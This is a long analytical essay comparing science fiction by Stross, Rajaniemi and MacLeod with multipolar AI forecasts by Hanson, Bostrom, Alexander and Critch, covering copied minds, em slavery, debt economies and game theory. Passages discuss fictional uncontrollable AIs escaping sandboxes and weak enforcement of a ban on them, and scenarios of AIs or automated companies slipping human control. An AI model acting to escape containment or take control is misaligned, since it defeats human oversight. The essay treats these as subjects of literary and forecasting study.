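Saturn's laws forbid limited companies and unlimited replicators, two of the fastest-multiplying entities in the book, but the guide for new arrivals mentions no limit on copying people. For this society to last, it would need such a limit and someone able to enforce it on every group that would gain by breaking it. It's hard to see how anyone could enforce it without becoming close to a singleton.

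### Incense and a three-armed boy

McCluskey also noticed that change seems to slow towards the end of the book, when it should be fastest. The early chapters introduce one novelty after another, but in the later ones new technology has less and less effect on how the characters live, which he found hard to reconcile with exponential change.

In the first story, Manfred has to absorb more than a megabyte of text a day to keep up. In the last story, Sirhan lights incense before consulting his dead grandfather's ghost, and Manni, a three-armed boy cloned from his great-grandfather Manfred, hunts toys around a sushi stall until his mother comes running. A machine can rebuild Manni's body in a minute, and his mother reaches him from light-years away, but his parents' worries would still make sense to a couple in the 1950s.

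Stross has Sirhan and Rita choose a traditionalist backwater where they can raise a family and avoid the upheavals that made their relatives miserable. They have also split into copies, and the ones that wanted adventure have left through the routers with Aineko. The story stays with the copies that wanted a quiet life, so it shows very little change. The upheaval continues among minds that no longer have anything a reader would recognise as a daily life, and Stross, like Vinge, rarely shows them.

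That is a fair defence of the plot, but it means the characters are a badly biased sample. Eight out of ten living humans take part in the change when it is fastest, yet by the end the novel follows a family that has opted out. A forecaster who pictures life after takeoff as ordinary family life with better machines may be making the same selection without noticing, because the people who have changed least are the easiest to imagine. In *Accelerando*, those people also have the least say over what happens to the planets.

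### Stross against the singularity

Stross has explicitly denied that the novel was a prediction. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) wrote that readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him, assuming he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He said he was not an extropian, and certainly not a libertarian, but had taken part in the extropians' online discussions since the early 1990s. This confirms that he knew the group, as the extropian vocabulary in "Lobsters" had suggested.

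He admitted that he couldn't prove a singularity impossible, but he thought it unlikely. Superhuman AI would have to develop from human-level AI, which he doubted would appear because human intelligence grew out of human bodies and the demands of survival. He also argued that people who pay for a machine want it to work, not to sleep, sulk or have aims of its own. He didn't want a self-driving car that argued about where to go, for example. And he expected ethical objections, since switching off a conscious program might be murder.

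Stross suggested that useful AIs might have no self of their own to protect. The novelist Karl Schroeder had proposed machines whose sense of self is fixed on the people they serve, and Stross had used the idea in his novel *Rule 34*. Such a machine would be no more likely to turn on its owner than a person is to shoot themselves in the head.

Stross thought uploading was possible but likely to start a religious war, and he suspected that the body would be harder to copy than the mind. He quoted Moravec's comparison of an uploaded human among purpose-built AIs to a deep-sea diver plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. This is very close to Sirhan's explanation in the novel of why human copies can't compete in Economics 2.0. The third argument dealt with Bostrom's suggestion that we may be living in a simulation. Stross thought nobody inside a simulation could ever test that idea.

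He concluded that there would be neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one, only machines that grew steadily more attentive to people's needs. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* reported this conclusion in June 2011.

A reader who signed himself Simon wouldn't want to rely on the first argument's claim that nobody will want to build a machine with its own aims. He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would do it tomorrow regardless of the consequences. The LessWrong post makes the same kind of objection to the novel. In both cases Stross needs everyone to hold back, so a single exception is enough to prove him wrong.

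Stross ended his essay by recommending a post, published that day, in which Hanson doubted that an AI could improve itself explosively. But in *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson (2011) called the essay strong on emotion and weak on argument. He thought most thoughtful believers in a singularity would accept nearly everything in it. Like Stross, they expected designers to leave human failings out of AI and doubted that unmodified uploads could compete for long.

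Hanson thought Stross had avoided the questions that matter. For AI, these were when it would arrive, how fast it would improve, how local that growth would be, and how fast the world economy would then grow. For uploads, they were whether they would come before powerful AI, how long nearly unmodified ones would dominate, and how far from human the most competitive minds would end up. It also isn't enough to say that few of our descendants would bother to simulate us. If one in a million simulated an ancestor, and descendants outnumbered ancestors by a billion to one, simulated ancestors would still outnumber real ones by a thousand to one.

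A multipolar forecast depends on the answer to Hanson's question about local growth. *Accelerando* assumes that many powers improve together, but Stross's essay gives no reason to expect this. Hanson blamed this omission on a revulsion against associating with singularity fans. A commenter on his post quoted Stross as saying much the same. Stross wasn't convinced that the singularity would never happen, but he was "deathly tired" of people demanding to know how soon they could upload.

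By 2025 AI had become much more capable, but Stross's attitude had hardly changed. When the LessWrong author asked him what a sensible attempt to prepare for the future would look like, and how he expected AI to turn out, Stross answered that he was a sceptic. He had already described the whole movement as a re-creation of Christianity by people who had rejected the religion, and he went on to outline a space opera with no singularity. He called current AI a "hype bubble" rather than real intelligence, and was pretty certain that it would burst within the next few months.

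The LessWrong author agreed that there was a bubble and that current systems solved problems rather shallowly, but expected training on a wide range of problems to take them further. The author added that the dotcom crash hadn't stopped the internet from dominating the market later. Another reader asked Stross to make his prediction testable, for example by giving 80% odds that shares in the chip designer Nvidia would be down to 80% of their then-current price in six months.

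The few months passed without a crash. One could still come, and Stross may turn out to have been wrong only about the date.

Even a crash wouldn't settle his other claim, that the systems aren't intelligent, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. Nor would it answer Hanson's questions from 2011 about how fast AI will improve and whether one project can get far ahead of the others.

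## Hannu Rajaniemi and Robin Hanson on copied minds, 2010 to 2016

In Hannu Rajaniemi's trilogy of *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014), the powers that share the solar system all use uploads and shun AIs designed from scratch, which they call dragons. Nobody is supposed to have a project to build such an AI, so it hardly matters whether one project could get far ahead of its rivals. Rajaniemi took his word for an upload, gogol, from Nikolai Gogol, whose novel *Dead Souls* is about a swindler who buys dead serfs who still exist on paper.

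The hero, Jean le Flambeur, is a gentleman thief. One of the solar system's rulers has him broken out of prison to steal for her. Rajaniemi explains so little that Gwern had to read the books twice before writing *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*. Rajaniemi, posting online as hannu (2024), wrote that Gwern "perfectly nails the emotional core" of the trilogy and that the review might be his favourite of all time. His praise supports the review's reading of the characters more than its account of the politics, which he didn't mention.

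### Founders, gaming clans and a city where time is money

The Sobornost rules the inner solar system, and its Founders have billions of copies, according to Orion's Arm's *Book Review*. The copies of one Founder form a copyclan and live in planet-sized computers. The Sobornost's goal, the Great Common Task, is to upload every mind and end death. Its members reject quantum technology with religious fervour because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so anything that depends on one can be lost for good.

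The Sobornost treats everyone else more or less as raw material. It tried to build minds unlike human ones, but gave up after the attempt produced the dragons. According to TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, all its systems now run on spliced and mutilated copies of human minds. The ban on dragons therefore has victims too, because the Sobornost has to use a mind taken from a person for tasks such as steering a missile.

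The Founders also program their gogols, including later copies of themselves, to worship them. Even so, the copies' interests don't always coincide, and some Founders are said to be at war with themselves.

The zoku, the Sobornost's main rivals, hold Saturn and the outer system. Each member carries jewels containing particles entangled with those in other members' jewels, so measurements on them give related results at any distance. Some readers have accused Rajaniemi of having the zoku use this to send messages faster than light, which is impossible. Gwern answers that the zoku use entanglement only to coordinate.

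Entangled particles can help players coordinate without exchanging messages. Suppose a referee separates two players and asks each of them question A or question B, chosen at random. They win if their yes-or-no answers match, unless both get question B, in which case their answers must differ. With only a plan agreed beforehand, they can win at most 75% of the time, for instance by always saying yes. With entangled particles and the right measurements, they can win about 85% of the time, although neither learns what the other was asked.

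A zoku also uses entanglement to decide who gets what. Members can ask the group for things in proportion to how entangled they are, and they have to help with other members' requests in return. A newcomer loses little by refusing, while an elder has the most influence and almost no freedom to refuse.

Le Flambeur cheats such a system in the opening chapter of *The Causal Angel* (Rajaniemi, 2014). The Highway-zoku manages the traffic between planets and rewards anyone who helps. Le Flambeur has a swarm of programs create a conflict over routes, solves it himself, and receives a promotion and some entanglement. Then he persuades refugee ships to search for better routes together, under a contract that secretly gives him a cut. The ships can't check the contract because the calculation would take longer than the universe will last. His automated bids make certain routes so desirable that the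 Highway-zoku moves the ship he is chasing onto a slower one. Along the way, a ship that refuses to accept losing a bid attacks two others, and their side attacks it in return.

The Highway-zoku doesn't know who caused the problems it rewards people for solving, so it ends up rewarding the person who caused them. Its members also can't act on their own suspicions, because their jewels force them to carry out the group's decisions.

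The Oubliette is a city carried around Mars on the backs of giant machines, and its people use Time as money. According to Gill's *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince*, citizens keep their Time in a Watch and spend it on goods, services and permission to have children. Anyone whose Time runs out enters the Quiet. The city stores the person's body and puts the mind to work in one of its machines, then eventually returns the mind to the body with a new supply of Time. The city therefore gets its slave labour from its own citizens, who take turns, though some have enough Time to put off their turn for a very long while.

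The citizens are proud of their privacy. Encryption protects their memories and keeps out pirates who steal minds for the Sobornost. The city began as a prison colony, but its citizens believe that they were once slaves and won their freedom in a revolution. A few hidden rulers hold a master key to the encryption and alter the memories of everyone who passes through the Quiet. Every citizen eventually does, so the rulers don't need an army.

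### The Dilemma Prison

The trilogy opens in a virtual prison where the Sobornost keeps millions of copies of le Flambeur. In the first chapter, included in Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011), each prisoner has a glass cell, a gun and four neighbours. Neighbours face each other in pairs, and each either shoots or holds fire. If only one shoots, the other is in serious trouble. If both shoot, it hurts a little. If both hold fire, it is "Christmas for both of us", but there is always a reason to shoot.

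This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory. Rajaniemi gives no scores, but the usual textbook numbers fit. If both players hold fire, each gets 3 points. If both shoot, each gets 1. If only one shoots, the shooter gets 5 and the other gets 0. Shooting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other holds fire and 1 instead of 0 if the other shoots. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of 3.

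The wardens, called Archons, hope that repeated play will lead to cooperation. One good strategy is tit-for-tat, which holds fire in the first game and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten games, two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each. A player who always shoots gets 14 points against a tit-for-tat neighbour, who gets 9. The shooter earns 5 of those points in the first game and 1 in each of the other nine.

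At the end of a round, prisoners who have outscored their neighbours are copied into the neighbours' cells, and the losers are erased. A prisoner who always shoots, surrounded by tit-for-tat players, scores 56 in total against four neighbours. Each neighbour scores 9 against the shooter and 90 against three friendlier players, for a total of 99, so the shooter is erased. If the neighbours had always held fire, the shooter would have scored 200 to their 90 and spread. Cooperative prisoners therefore survive only if they remember who shot at them and shoot back.

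Le Flambeur has two games left against a warmind, a military gogol that plays tit-for-tat. Both shot in the last game, so the warmind will shoot in the next one. Under the standard prisoner's dilemma scores, he can shoot twice and draw 2–2, or hold fire and then shoot and draw 5–5, but he can't finish ahead. He has to get his points from his other neighbours. He gets a few from a woman who ignores him. The last neighbour looks like another le Flambeur, offers to help, and then shoots him in the head. This is the All-Defector, a prison legend that never cooperates and always appears to its victims as themselves.

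Trusting a real copy would have been reasonable. If two le Flambeurs have the same mind in the same state and see the same things, they will make the same choice, so neither can shoot while the other holds fire. They get 3 points each if they both hold fire and 1 point each if they both shoot.

Copies of a mind become less alike over time, especially in a prison where the Archons alter every mind a little each time it dies. If p is the probability that the copy does whatever le Flambeur does, holding fire earns him 3p points on average, and shooting earns him p + 5(1 − p). Holding fire is better when 7p is greater than 5, so he needs to be more than about 71% sure that the copy will match him.

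Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some think a choice should depend only on what it causes. Since le Flambeur's choice doesn't cause his copy's, they think he should shoot and gain a point or two whatever the copy does. The usual reply is that people who reason this way have copies who reason the same way, so both shoot and keep getting 1 point.

He also needs to know that the other player is a copy. Suppose that true copies always match him, but a fraction f of the le Flambeurs he meets are the All-Defector in disguise. Holding fire earns an average of 3(1 − f) points and shooting earns 1, so holding fire is better as long as fewer than two-thirds of them are impostors. That fraction can rise quickly, because the All-Defector gets 5 points from everyone who trusts it and the prison gives high scorers more copies.

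Copies who want the same thing for the world, and don't mind which of them gets it, face no dilemma. They would add their scores together and cooperate, since that gives a total of 6, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. The Founders try to be copies of this kind, but le Flambeur's copies each want to get themselves out. When Mieli, a warrior, rescues one of them, he tells her that prison has reformed him and he can't steal anything. She says she will throw him out and go back for another, and he gives in at once. In Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads, wages fall for much the same reason, because an upload with millions of interchangeable copies can't hold out for better terms.

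### What a cheat would gain from a dragon

The dragons have no consciousness and pursue only power and growth. The Sobornost shut them inside closed virtual worlds called sandboxes, and nobody is sure that anything could stop one that escaped. Gwern calls the ban on them a "fragile equilibrium".

If nobody can control a dragon, the ban doesn't need much enforcement, because anyone who released one would probably be among its first victims. The ban becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only if someone who breaks it can control the dragon.

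By the start of *The Causal Angel*, the Founder Matjek Chen has used dragons against Earth and they have eaten it. They spared only an old computer holding a copy of Chen at the age of four, which they were forbidden to touch. A weapon that obeys even one such order is much more tempting to use than one that eats everybody, because its owner can protect what he loves.

The temptation to release a dragon depends on how its owner is doing. Suppose its maker would gain 10 if the dragon stayed under control and lose 100 if it didn't. Releasing it is then worthwhile only if the maker is at least 91% sure of controlling it. If a ruler is about to lose everything anyway, a runaway dragon might add a loss of only 5, and a 34% chance of control is enough. The ban is therefore weakest when somebody is losing a war, and within days of Earth's destruction the Founders are fighting one another.

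Rajaniemi doesn't seem to have given anyone the job of checking. The dragons are inside the Sobornost's own computers, where the zoku can't look, and even an inspector the Sobornost let in would have to find one program on a machine as large as a planet. Finding out afterwards what happened isn't much easier. Le Flambeur searches the public recordings of Earth's last days and finds that someone has tampered with all of them, including zoku data with supposedly unforgeable quantum watermarks. He finally gets an accurate account from the private archives of Mars.

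Nobody punishes Chen, either. People in the asteroid belt conclude that the Sobornost has started to absorb everyone by force, and they flee.

The balance of power had held for a long time before that, perhaps for a reason nobody intended. Gwern reads the books as implying that the Sobornost hadn't conquered the whole solar system partly because it was busy containing its dragons. If so, destroying every dragon would also have been dangerous, because it would have freed the Sobornost, the strongest power, to attack the rest.

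The All-Defector, which escaped from the prison with le Flambeur, takes cheating to its extreme. It plans to rewrite this universe's physical laws first, because other universes might already be rewriting theirs to expand and erase their neighbours. To do this it needs the Kaminari Jewel, which refuses anyone whose ideals are unworthy. The Jewel can therefore inspect motives, which a ban on dragons would require and none of the powers can do. In the end the Jewel sends the zoku to their own universe and leaves the old one to the Sobornost. Like Vinge, Rajaniemi needed invented physics to end the contest, and his two great powers stop fighting only because they now live in separate universes.

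### Whether copied workers would be slaves

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expanded his essay into a book about a world where uploads, or ems, do nearly all the work. Copying still pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. As Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, copies of the same person form clans, which may share money, legal liability and political representation.

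Hanson gave his exact scenario less than one chance in a thousand. He expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures that meet his main assumptions, and in at least 10% of all futures. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg compared the book to first novels such as *The Quantum Thief*, in which an author finally uses ideas saved up over years.

Rajaniemi and Hanson start from nearly the same invention, but the political scientist Henry Farrell thought their societies were close to opposites. He argued in Washington Monthly that Hanson puts markets first and either subordinates hierarchy to them or pushes it aside. In Rajaniemi's solar system, the techniques that make gogols can also reshape and break them, which leads to a vast hierarchy of exploitation. Farrell also thought Hanson was inconsistent about whether ems would be free. In some places Hanson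 says ems would detect that they had been enslaved and refuse to cooperate, and in others he says his forecast is the same whether or not they are enslaved.

Farrell suspected that the second position had awkward implications. He mentioned a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which there is no property and the strong take what they want from the weak. It has an efficient equilibrium, as a market does. Hanson relies heavily on the idea that competition favours efficient arrangements, but a forecaster can't tell from an arrangement's efficiency alone whether its workers will be free.

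Hanson replied in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that much of the book doesn't depend on whether ems are slaves, though some of it does. He also pointed out an inconsistency: Farrell doubted that anyone could predict the general shape of a distant society, yet suspected that the future would be more like Rajaniemi's than Hanson's. Hanson added that Rajaniemi liked the book, so he presumably didn't see it as the opposite of his own work. This is weak evidence, because Rajaniemi calls Hanson's future "chillingly plausible" in his endorsement on the Age of Em website, and he could have meant that a market in copied people is horrifying too.

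Hanson gave a fuller answer to a harsher critic. The economist Bryan Caplan predicted that most ems would effectively be slaves. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and whoever made the first copies could choose docile people to copy. Caplan thought that employers treat workers well mainly because they don't know what each worker can do. With ems they could find out, by running a few dozen copies under threat of death and recording the results. They could then promise the other copies horrible pain if they did any worse. (Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.)

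In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson distinguished degrees of ownership. An owner with full control uses pain to force people into work they hate. Under mixed control, slaves decide many details for themselves and keep some of what they earn. Under debt, people mostly run their own lives but owe payments. He found that full control suited rowing galleys and picking cotton, while owners who needed judgement or creativity had usually given slaves more freedom. He expected most em jobs to be too complex for full control to be efficient, and thought debt would work well enough without slavery.

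He also argued that slaves had usually been a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that some of Hanson's statements were simply wrong. The American figure was wrong, since the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves in the slave states, about a third of the population. That is still a minority, but it means that a modern market economy with strong property rights had proportionally far more slaves than Hanson thought.

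Enslaving an em is profitable only if it costs less than hiring one. An employer pays a free em's running expenses plus any wages above them, while a slave's owner pays the same running expenses plus supervision. In Hanson's economy, competition has already pushed wages down almost to running expenses, so poverty would protect ems from slavery by leaving owners little to take. A reader commenting on his post imagined ems earning 0.1% more than they need to survive, in which case an owner who spent 0.1% on guards would save nothing.

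But the same reader noticed that an owner could brutalise one em until it obeyed, and then copy it. If breaking a mind costs a million units and the owner runs a million copies, breaking it adds only one unit to the cost of each worker. The experience of past slaveholders is a poor guide, because they had to guard every captive separately. Hanson conceded that, if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

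With supervision that cheap, whether ems are enslaved depends on whether frightened ems work better than willing ones. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. Hanson answered that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody gets the best out of such people by torturing them. I think Hanson has the better argument. The Soviet scientists also had prizes, comfortable houses and a cause many of them believed in, so it's hard to know how much the fear added.

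The Sobornost, however, can edit its workers until they adore their masters, so it doesn't have to choose between threats and wages. Hanson's ems are made by copying brains without understanding how they think, so employers can select whom to copy but can't edit them much. This technical difference explains much of the political one. If editing stays crude, skilled ems will probably need decent treatment, and Hanson's market is a fair guess. If it becomes precise, owners can make slaves who work as eagerly as volunteers, and Rajaniemi's hierarchy looks much more likely. Selection alone might achieve some of the same effect, since an employer needs only one suitably devoted person to copy.

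Hanson also argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that ems would start out free. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers who expected good treatment, unless somebody killed them against their will. Such killings happen in Rajaniemi's history. Recruiters for an upload camp persuade parents who have lost everything in a disaster to give up their children, and pirates later steal the minds of adults on Mars.

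Hanson expects copies made for a short task to accept being ended afterwards, since other copies will live on, but even willing ems might change their minds. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* calls this arrangement a huge potential source of conflict, because each copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. Likewise, having millions of other copies alive in the Dilemma Prison doesn't make le Flambeur any readier to die.

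In Hanson's book, as in his essay, humans live off their share of the em economy. He called this a reasonable hope if ems use the same laws and banks as humans. Caplan noted that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in that year, humans would have about a 40% chance of losing everything. Hanson replied that a reasonable hope isn't a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two his book covers. Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation decides independently. Even if that's wrong, a peace that lasts thousands of years for ems may be very short for humans.

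Farrell and Hanson may each be describing part of the same society. Miller and Drexler expected computer markets to contain islands of central direction, much as ordinary markets contain firms. A copyclan could be such an island, a hierarchy that competes with others in a market. The Sobornost is an island that has grown to cover the inner solar system. Hanson gives reasons why workers might do well among many competing clans, but far fewer reasons why the clans would stay small.

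### Born in debt

Stross's *Neptune's Brood* (2013) is about debt, which Hanson thought could serve the same purpose as slavery. The novel takes place around the year 7000, among the descendants of robots that outlived humanity. Krina, the narrator, began life owing her mother a "debt of instantiation", the cost of making her, with interest, and needed decades of hard work to pay it off. In his review for Strange Horizons, Matt Hilliard notices how carefully she denies having been "harshly exploited", but still finds her world grim and heartless. The few who control the financial system hold the wealth and power. Like Hanson's debtors, Krina is mostly free to choose her work and where she lives, but she never agreed to the loan.

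Stross also had to invent a currency that works between stars. Fast money, which is cash, and medium money, such as the value of a house, might be worthless by the time they reached another system. Slow money is backed by the wealth of an entire star system, and a trusted third party in another system must sign every payment. If the nearest suitable third party is five light-years away, the request and reply take ten years. This delay keeps the currency from collapsing before its owners hear that something is wrong.

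Miller and Drexler wanted a bank that two machines could both trust even if they didn't trust each other. Stross replaces the bank with other star systems that act as witnesses, so no single ruler has to manage the money, but his scheme still needs witnesses who don't collude.

In *Accelerando* the cleverest minds stay near the sun, but in *Neptune's Brood* debt pushes the robots outwards. A new colony costs so much that it can repay its founders only by founding colonies of its own, which then owe money to it. If every colony founds two more, the thirtieth generation needs about a billion stars. The scheme needs an endless supply of new stars and debtors, so the last colonies to join will never get their money back. Stross avoids this ending with an invention that destroys the slow economy but leaves people able to travel.

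Hilliard's main complaint is that the characters are too human. They can copy and edit themselves like files, yet they weep, eat with their mouths, and look at screens to read the news. This also weakens the novel's economics. People who can edit themselves could remove their wish to be free of debt, or their creditors could remove it, and then the loan would hardly need legal enforcement.

Ken MacLeod's trilogy *The Corporation Wars*, which began in 2016, has both uploads and the kind of artificial minds that the powers in Rajaniemi's novels refuse to build. Robots working for rival companies become conscious and rebel, and the companies revive dead soldiers as uploads to fight them. Farrell recommended the first book at the end of his essay on Hanson. He described its background as a wider struggle between rough equivalents of progressives and of followers of the anti-democratic blogger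 Mencius Moldbug. The uploads still care about the war they died in and bring their loyalties from it to a dispute that began between mining companies.

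## What authors of multipolar forecasts took from fiction, 2014 to 2026

People who forecast multipolar futures mostly credit one another for their ideas. Readers of Nick Bostrom traced his scenario to Robin Hanson, the blogger Scott Alexander credited Hanson and the philosopher Nick Land, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch credited Alexander. They seldom mention fiction, and the story that comes up most often is Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955).

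### Bostrom and the novels he didn't read

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about a single AI taking over, but in chapter 11 he considers what happens if none does. He assumes that cheap machine workers arrive quickly, that governments hardly regulate them, and that property rights hold. Wages then fall to the price of a machine that can do the same job, which may be too little for a human to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. If new minds can draw on a common pool of resources, they multiply until the pool runs short, but this need not happen if each mind has to pay for the copies it makes.

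The chapter becomes bleaker as it goes on, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a guide written for an online reading group in January 2015. Employers might select minds that enjoy serving them, and switch copies off once a job is finished. Minds might outsource more and more of their thinking until they were hardly separate individuals. They might even stop being conscious, if consciousness didn't help them earn a wage. Earth could then have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

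This is very close to what Sirhan says in *Accelerando* about minds that join Economics 2.0 and break up into bidders. The idea is much more unusual than AIs trading with one another, so the likeness might show influence. It's hard to tell from the dates, because Bostrom had already described minds dissolving in this way in "The Future of Human Evolution", published in 2004 while *Asimov's* was still publishing Stross's stories.

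Bostrom dislikes science fiction, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of him for *The New Yorker*. He told Khatchadourian that he had never been keen on stories that only try to present amazing ideas. He cares whether there is a good enough reason to change how likely one thinks something is. Years later, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he had read science fiction when he was younger. He said he hadn't and still wasn't that into it, though many of his friends and colleagues were. He also said that *The Matrix* hadn't inspired his argument that we may be living in a simulation, and that he couldn't remember whether he saw the film when it came out.

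Bostrom had a motive to play down any debt to novels. He told Khatchadourian that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away for fear of being taken for crackpots. But he gave much the same answer in both interviews. He also joined the extropians' email list in 1996, became an active member, and could have got most of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* from the people there.

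Bayesian Investor (2014), the blog of Peter McCluskey, described Bostrom's chapter as probably inspired by Hanson's writings, with more about the risks and less about which outcome was most likely. McCluskey named Hanson even though he knew the obvious fictional candidate, *Accelerando*, which he had reviewed nine years earlier. Alexander also compared Bostrom's scenario to Hanson's in a July 2014 post that survives as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). Neither post proves where Bostrom got the idea, but together with his own statements they make a novel an unlikely source.

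McCluskey also complained that Bostrom seemed to doubt that anyone could do much about a world with several superhuman AIs. McCluskey wanted to know how humans could bargain for a habitable niche in such a world. Stross's refugees face the same question, and they settle around a star that nobody else wants yet, without really bargaining for it.

One member of the reading group did propose an arrangement for copied minds, in which all the copies of one person would count as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and a fixed income, and would have to support any further copies themselves. Nobody could then win an election by copying supporters, or make other families poorer by multiplying. This addresses the Franklin Collective's question in Stross's *Accelerando* about how many votes a shared mind should have, but the member compared the proposal to the traditional family and didn't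 mention Stross. Anyone who thinks about elections among copied minds will probably run into this problem, whether or not they have read the novel.

Other members found two faults in it. First, somebody would have to stop the stronger families from robbing the weaker ones, and an authority powerful enough to do that would be much like a singleton. Second, most people could be poor even if few families were. Suppose ten families each receive 1,000 units a year, and nine of them have 10 members while the tenth has 10,000. Members of the nine small families get 100 units each, but members of the tenth, who make up 99% of the population, get a tenth of a unit each.

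### Who knew whom

Hanson published his upload economy in 1994, four years before Stross wrote the first *Accelerando* story, so he can't have taken the idea from Stross's novels. It is more plausible that Hanson influenced Stross, because Stross was following the extropians' discussions in the early 1990s, when Hanson was taking part in them.

Rajaniemi and Ken MacLeod both read drafts of Stross's *Accelerando*, and Rajaniemi belonged to the same Edinburgh writers' group as Stross. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat Stross's companies that own themselves, Rajaniemi's copied minds, and MacLeod's robots working for rival companies as three independent guesses that agree. The same caution applies to the forecasters, since Bostrom and Hanson belonged to the same email list and Alexander was reading both of them.

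Anders Sandberg is the person most likely to have carried ideas between the two groups. He was on the extropians' list, and told Khatchadourian that following it was like listening in on the debates of the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. In 2000 he helped found Orion's Arm, a fictional universe that volunteers build together online. Its superintelligent AIs rule rival interstellar empires, and ordinary people live under them much as they might under gods. Sandberg later worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and in 2008 he and Bostrom wrote a long technical report on how to emulate a brain.

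Someone who had helped to invent a society of many superintelligences was working with Bostrom while he wrote his book. Staff at the institute also discussed whether one machine intelligence spanning the galaxies would make for a more ethical future than a space empire of millions of digital minds. Bostrom could have picked up ideas from colleagues who loved novels he had never read. We can't rule this out from his interviews, because he might not know where his colleagues got an idea.

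### A company with nobody in it

Alexander, a psychiatrist, published *Ascended Economy?* (2016) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His scenario starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice.

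The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, algorithms lend money to algorithms that sell goods to one another. The economy builds mines and railways and perhaps conquers other planets, though nobody wants any of it. Alexander compares the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

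He then argues against himself. The first companies had to sell things to humans, and later ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person. He looks for ways the chain could break. A steel company that wanted only mining robots and a robot company that wanted only steel might get stuck buying from each other forever. Alternatively, each company in a long chain might serve the next one slightly wrongly. If each step kept 99% of what people originally wanted, a hundred steps would keep about 37% of it, and if each step kept 95%, a hundred would keep less than 1%. (Alexander describes the hundred layers but gives no percentages.)

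Alexander makes a similar argument about ownership. He thinks humans should always be the shareholders at the bottom, even if companies invest in other companies, because a human has to invest in the first one, though he adds "is this right?" in brackets. Stross had already imagined an exception in "Troubadour", where Manfred's companies own one another in a circle. Manfred set them up, but tracing their ownership never leads to a human. If Alexander had been drawing on the story, he would probably have noticed the answer to his question in it.

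Alexander names no novel in the essay. He calls it "inspired by" Land, though he worries that he has misread Land, and he builds on Hanson's *The Age of Em*. His idea of a company that runs itself comes from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network where people can write contracts as programs, and from the DAO, an investment fund on that network with no managers. Well over a decade before the DAO existed, Stross had published a story about companies whose rules were computer code. If fiction did contribute, it may have influenced the engineers, and Alexander could have picked up the idea from their work without knowing its history.

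Alexander jokes that he shouldn't guess too much about Ethereum because its inventor, Vitalik Buterin, probably reads his blog. Buterin has since become a forecaster himself. In essays since 2023, he has argued for developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology, so that no single group or AI ends up in control. By 2023 he had spent about ten years building a network with no central owner, which could by itself explain why he prefers a world of many powers.

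Alexander's self-running companies are as hard to control as Stross's, but for a different reason. Manfred's companies swap assets too fast for a court to follow. Alexander imagines a ride-sharing program that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a share to anyone who will host it. A government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the company it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. This difference weakens the evidence for a link between the two writers.

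Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of the scenario in Alexander's review of *The Age of Em*. Alexander expected employers to drug and alter ems until they wanted nothing except work, and thought an economy of such ems would hardly differ from one with nobody in it. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeated his 1994 point that useful habits such as rest would survive competition, and added that a mind that wanders may find a problem that a focused one would miss. He said an em economy would copy someone like Alexander unchanged, because Alexander wrote long, careful essays while holding a demanding full-time job.

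One of Hanson's readers thought even a slight improvement could change the workforce. If researchers altered an em to do the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could make a fortune by charging those copies 5% of their wages. That would encourage others to look for the next improvement. Useful habits might survive for a while, but only until somebody found a cheaper substitute.

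Alexander didn't expect his well-known multipolar scenario to happen. He thought superintelligence would probably take off fast inside a laboratory, before anybody could build an economy around it. In a note at the top of his 2014 post on Bostrom, he admitted that everything after the halfway mark should have been a science fiction story, but he was too lazy to change it.

### The same disaster three times

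Critch's forecasts look even more like fiction, because he presents them as stories. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about processes that keep going no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

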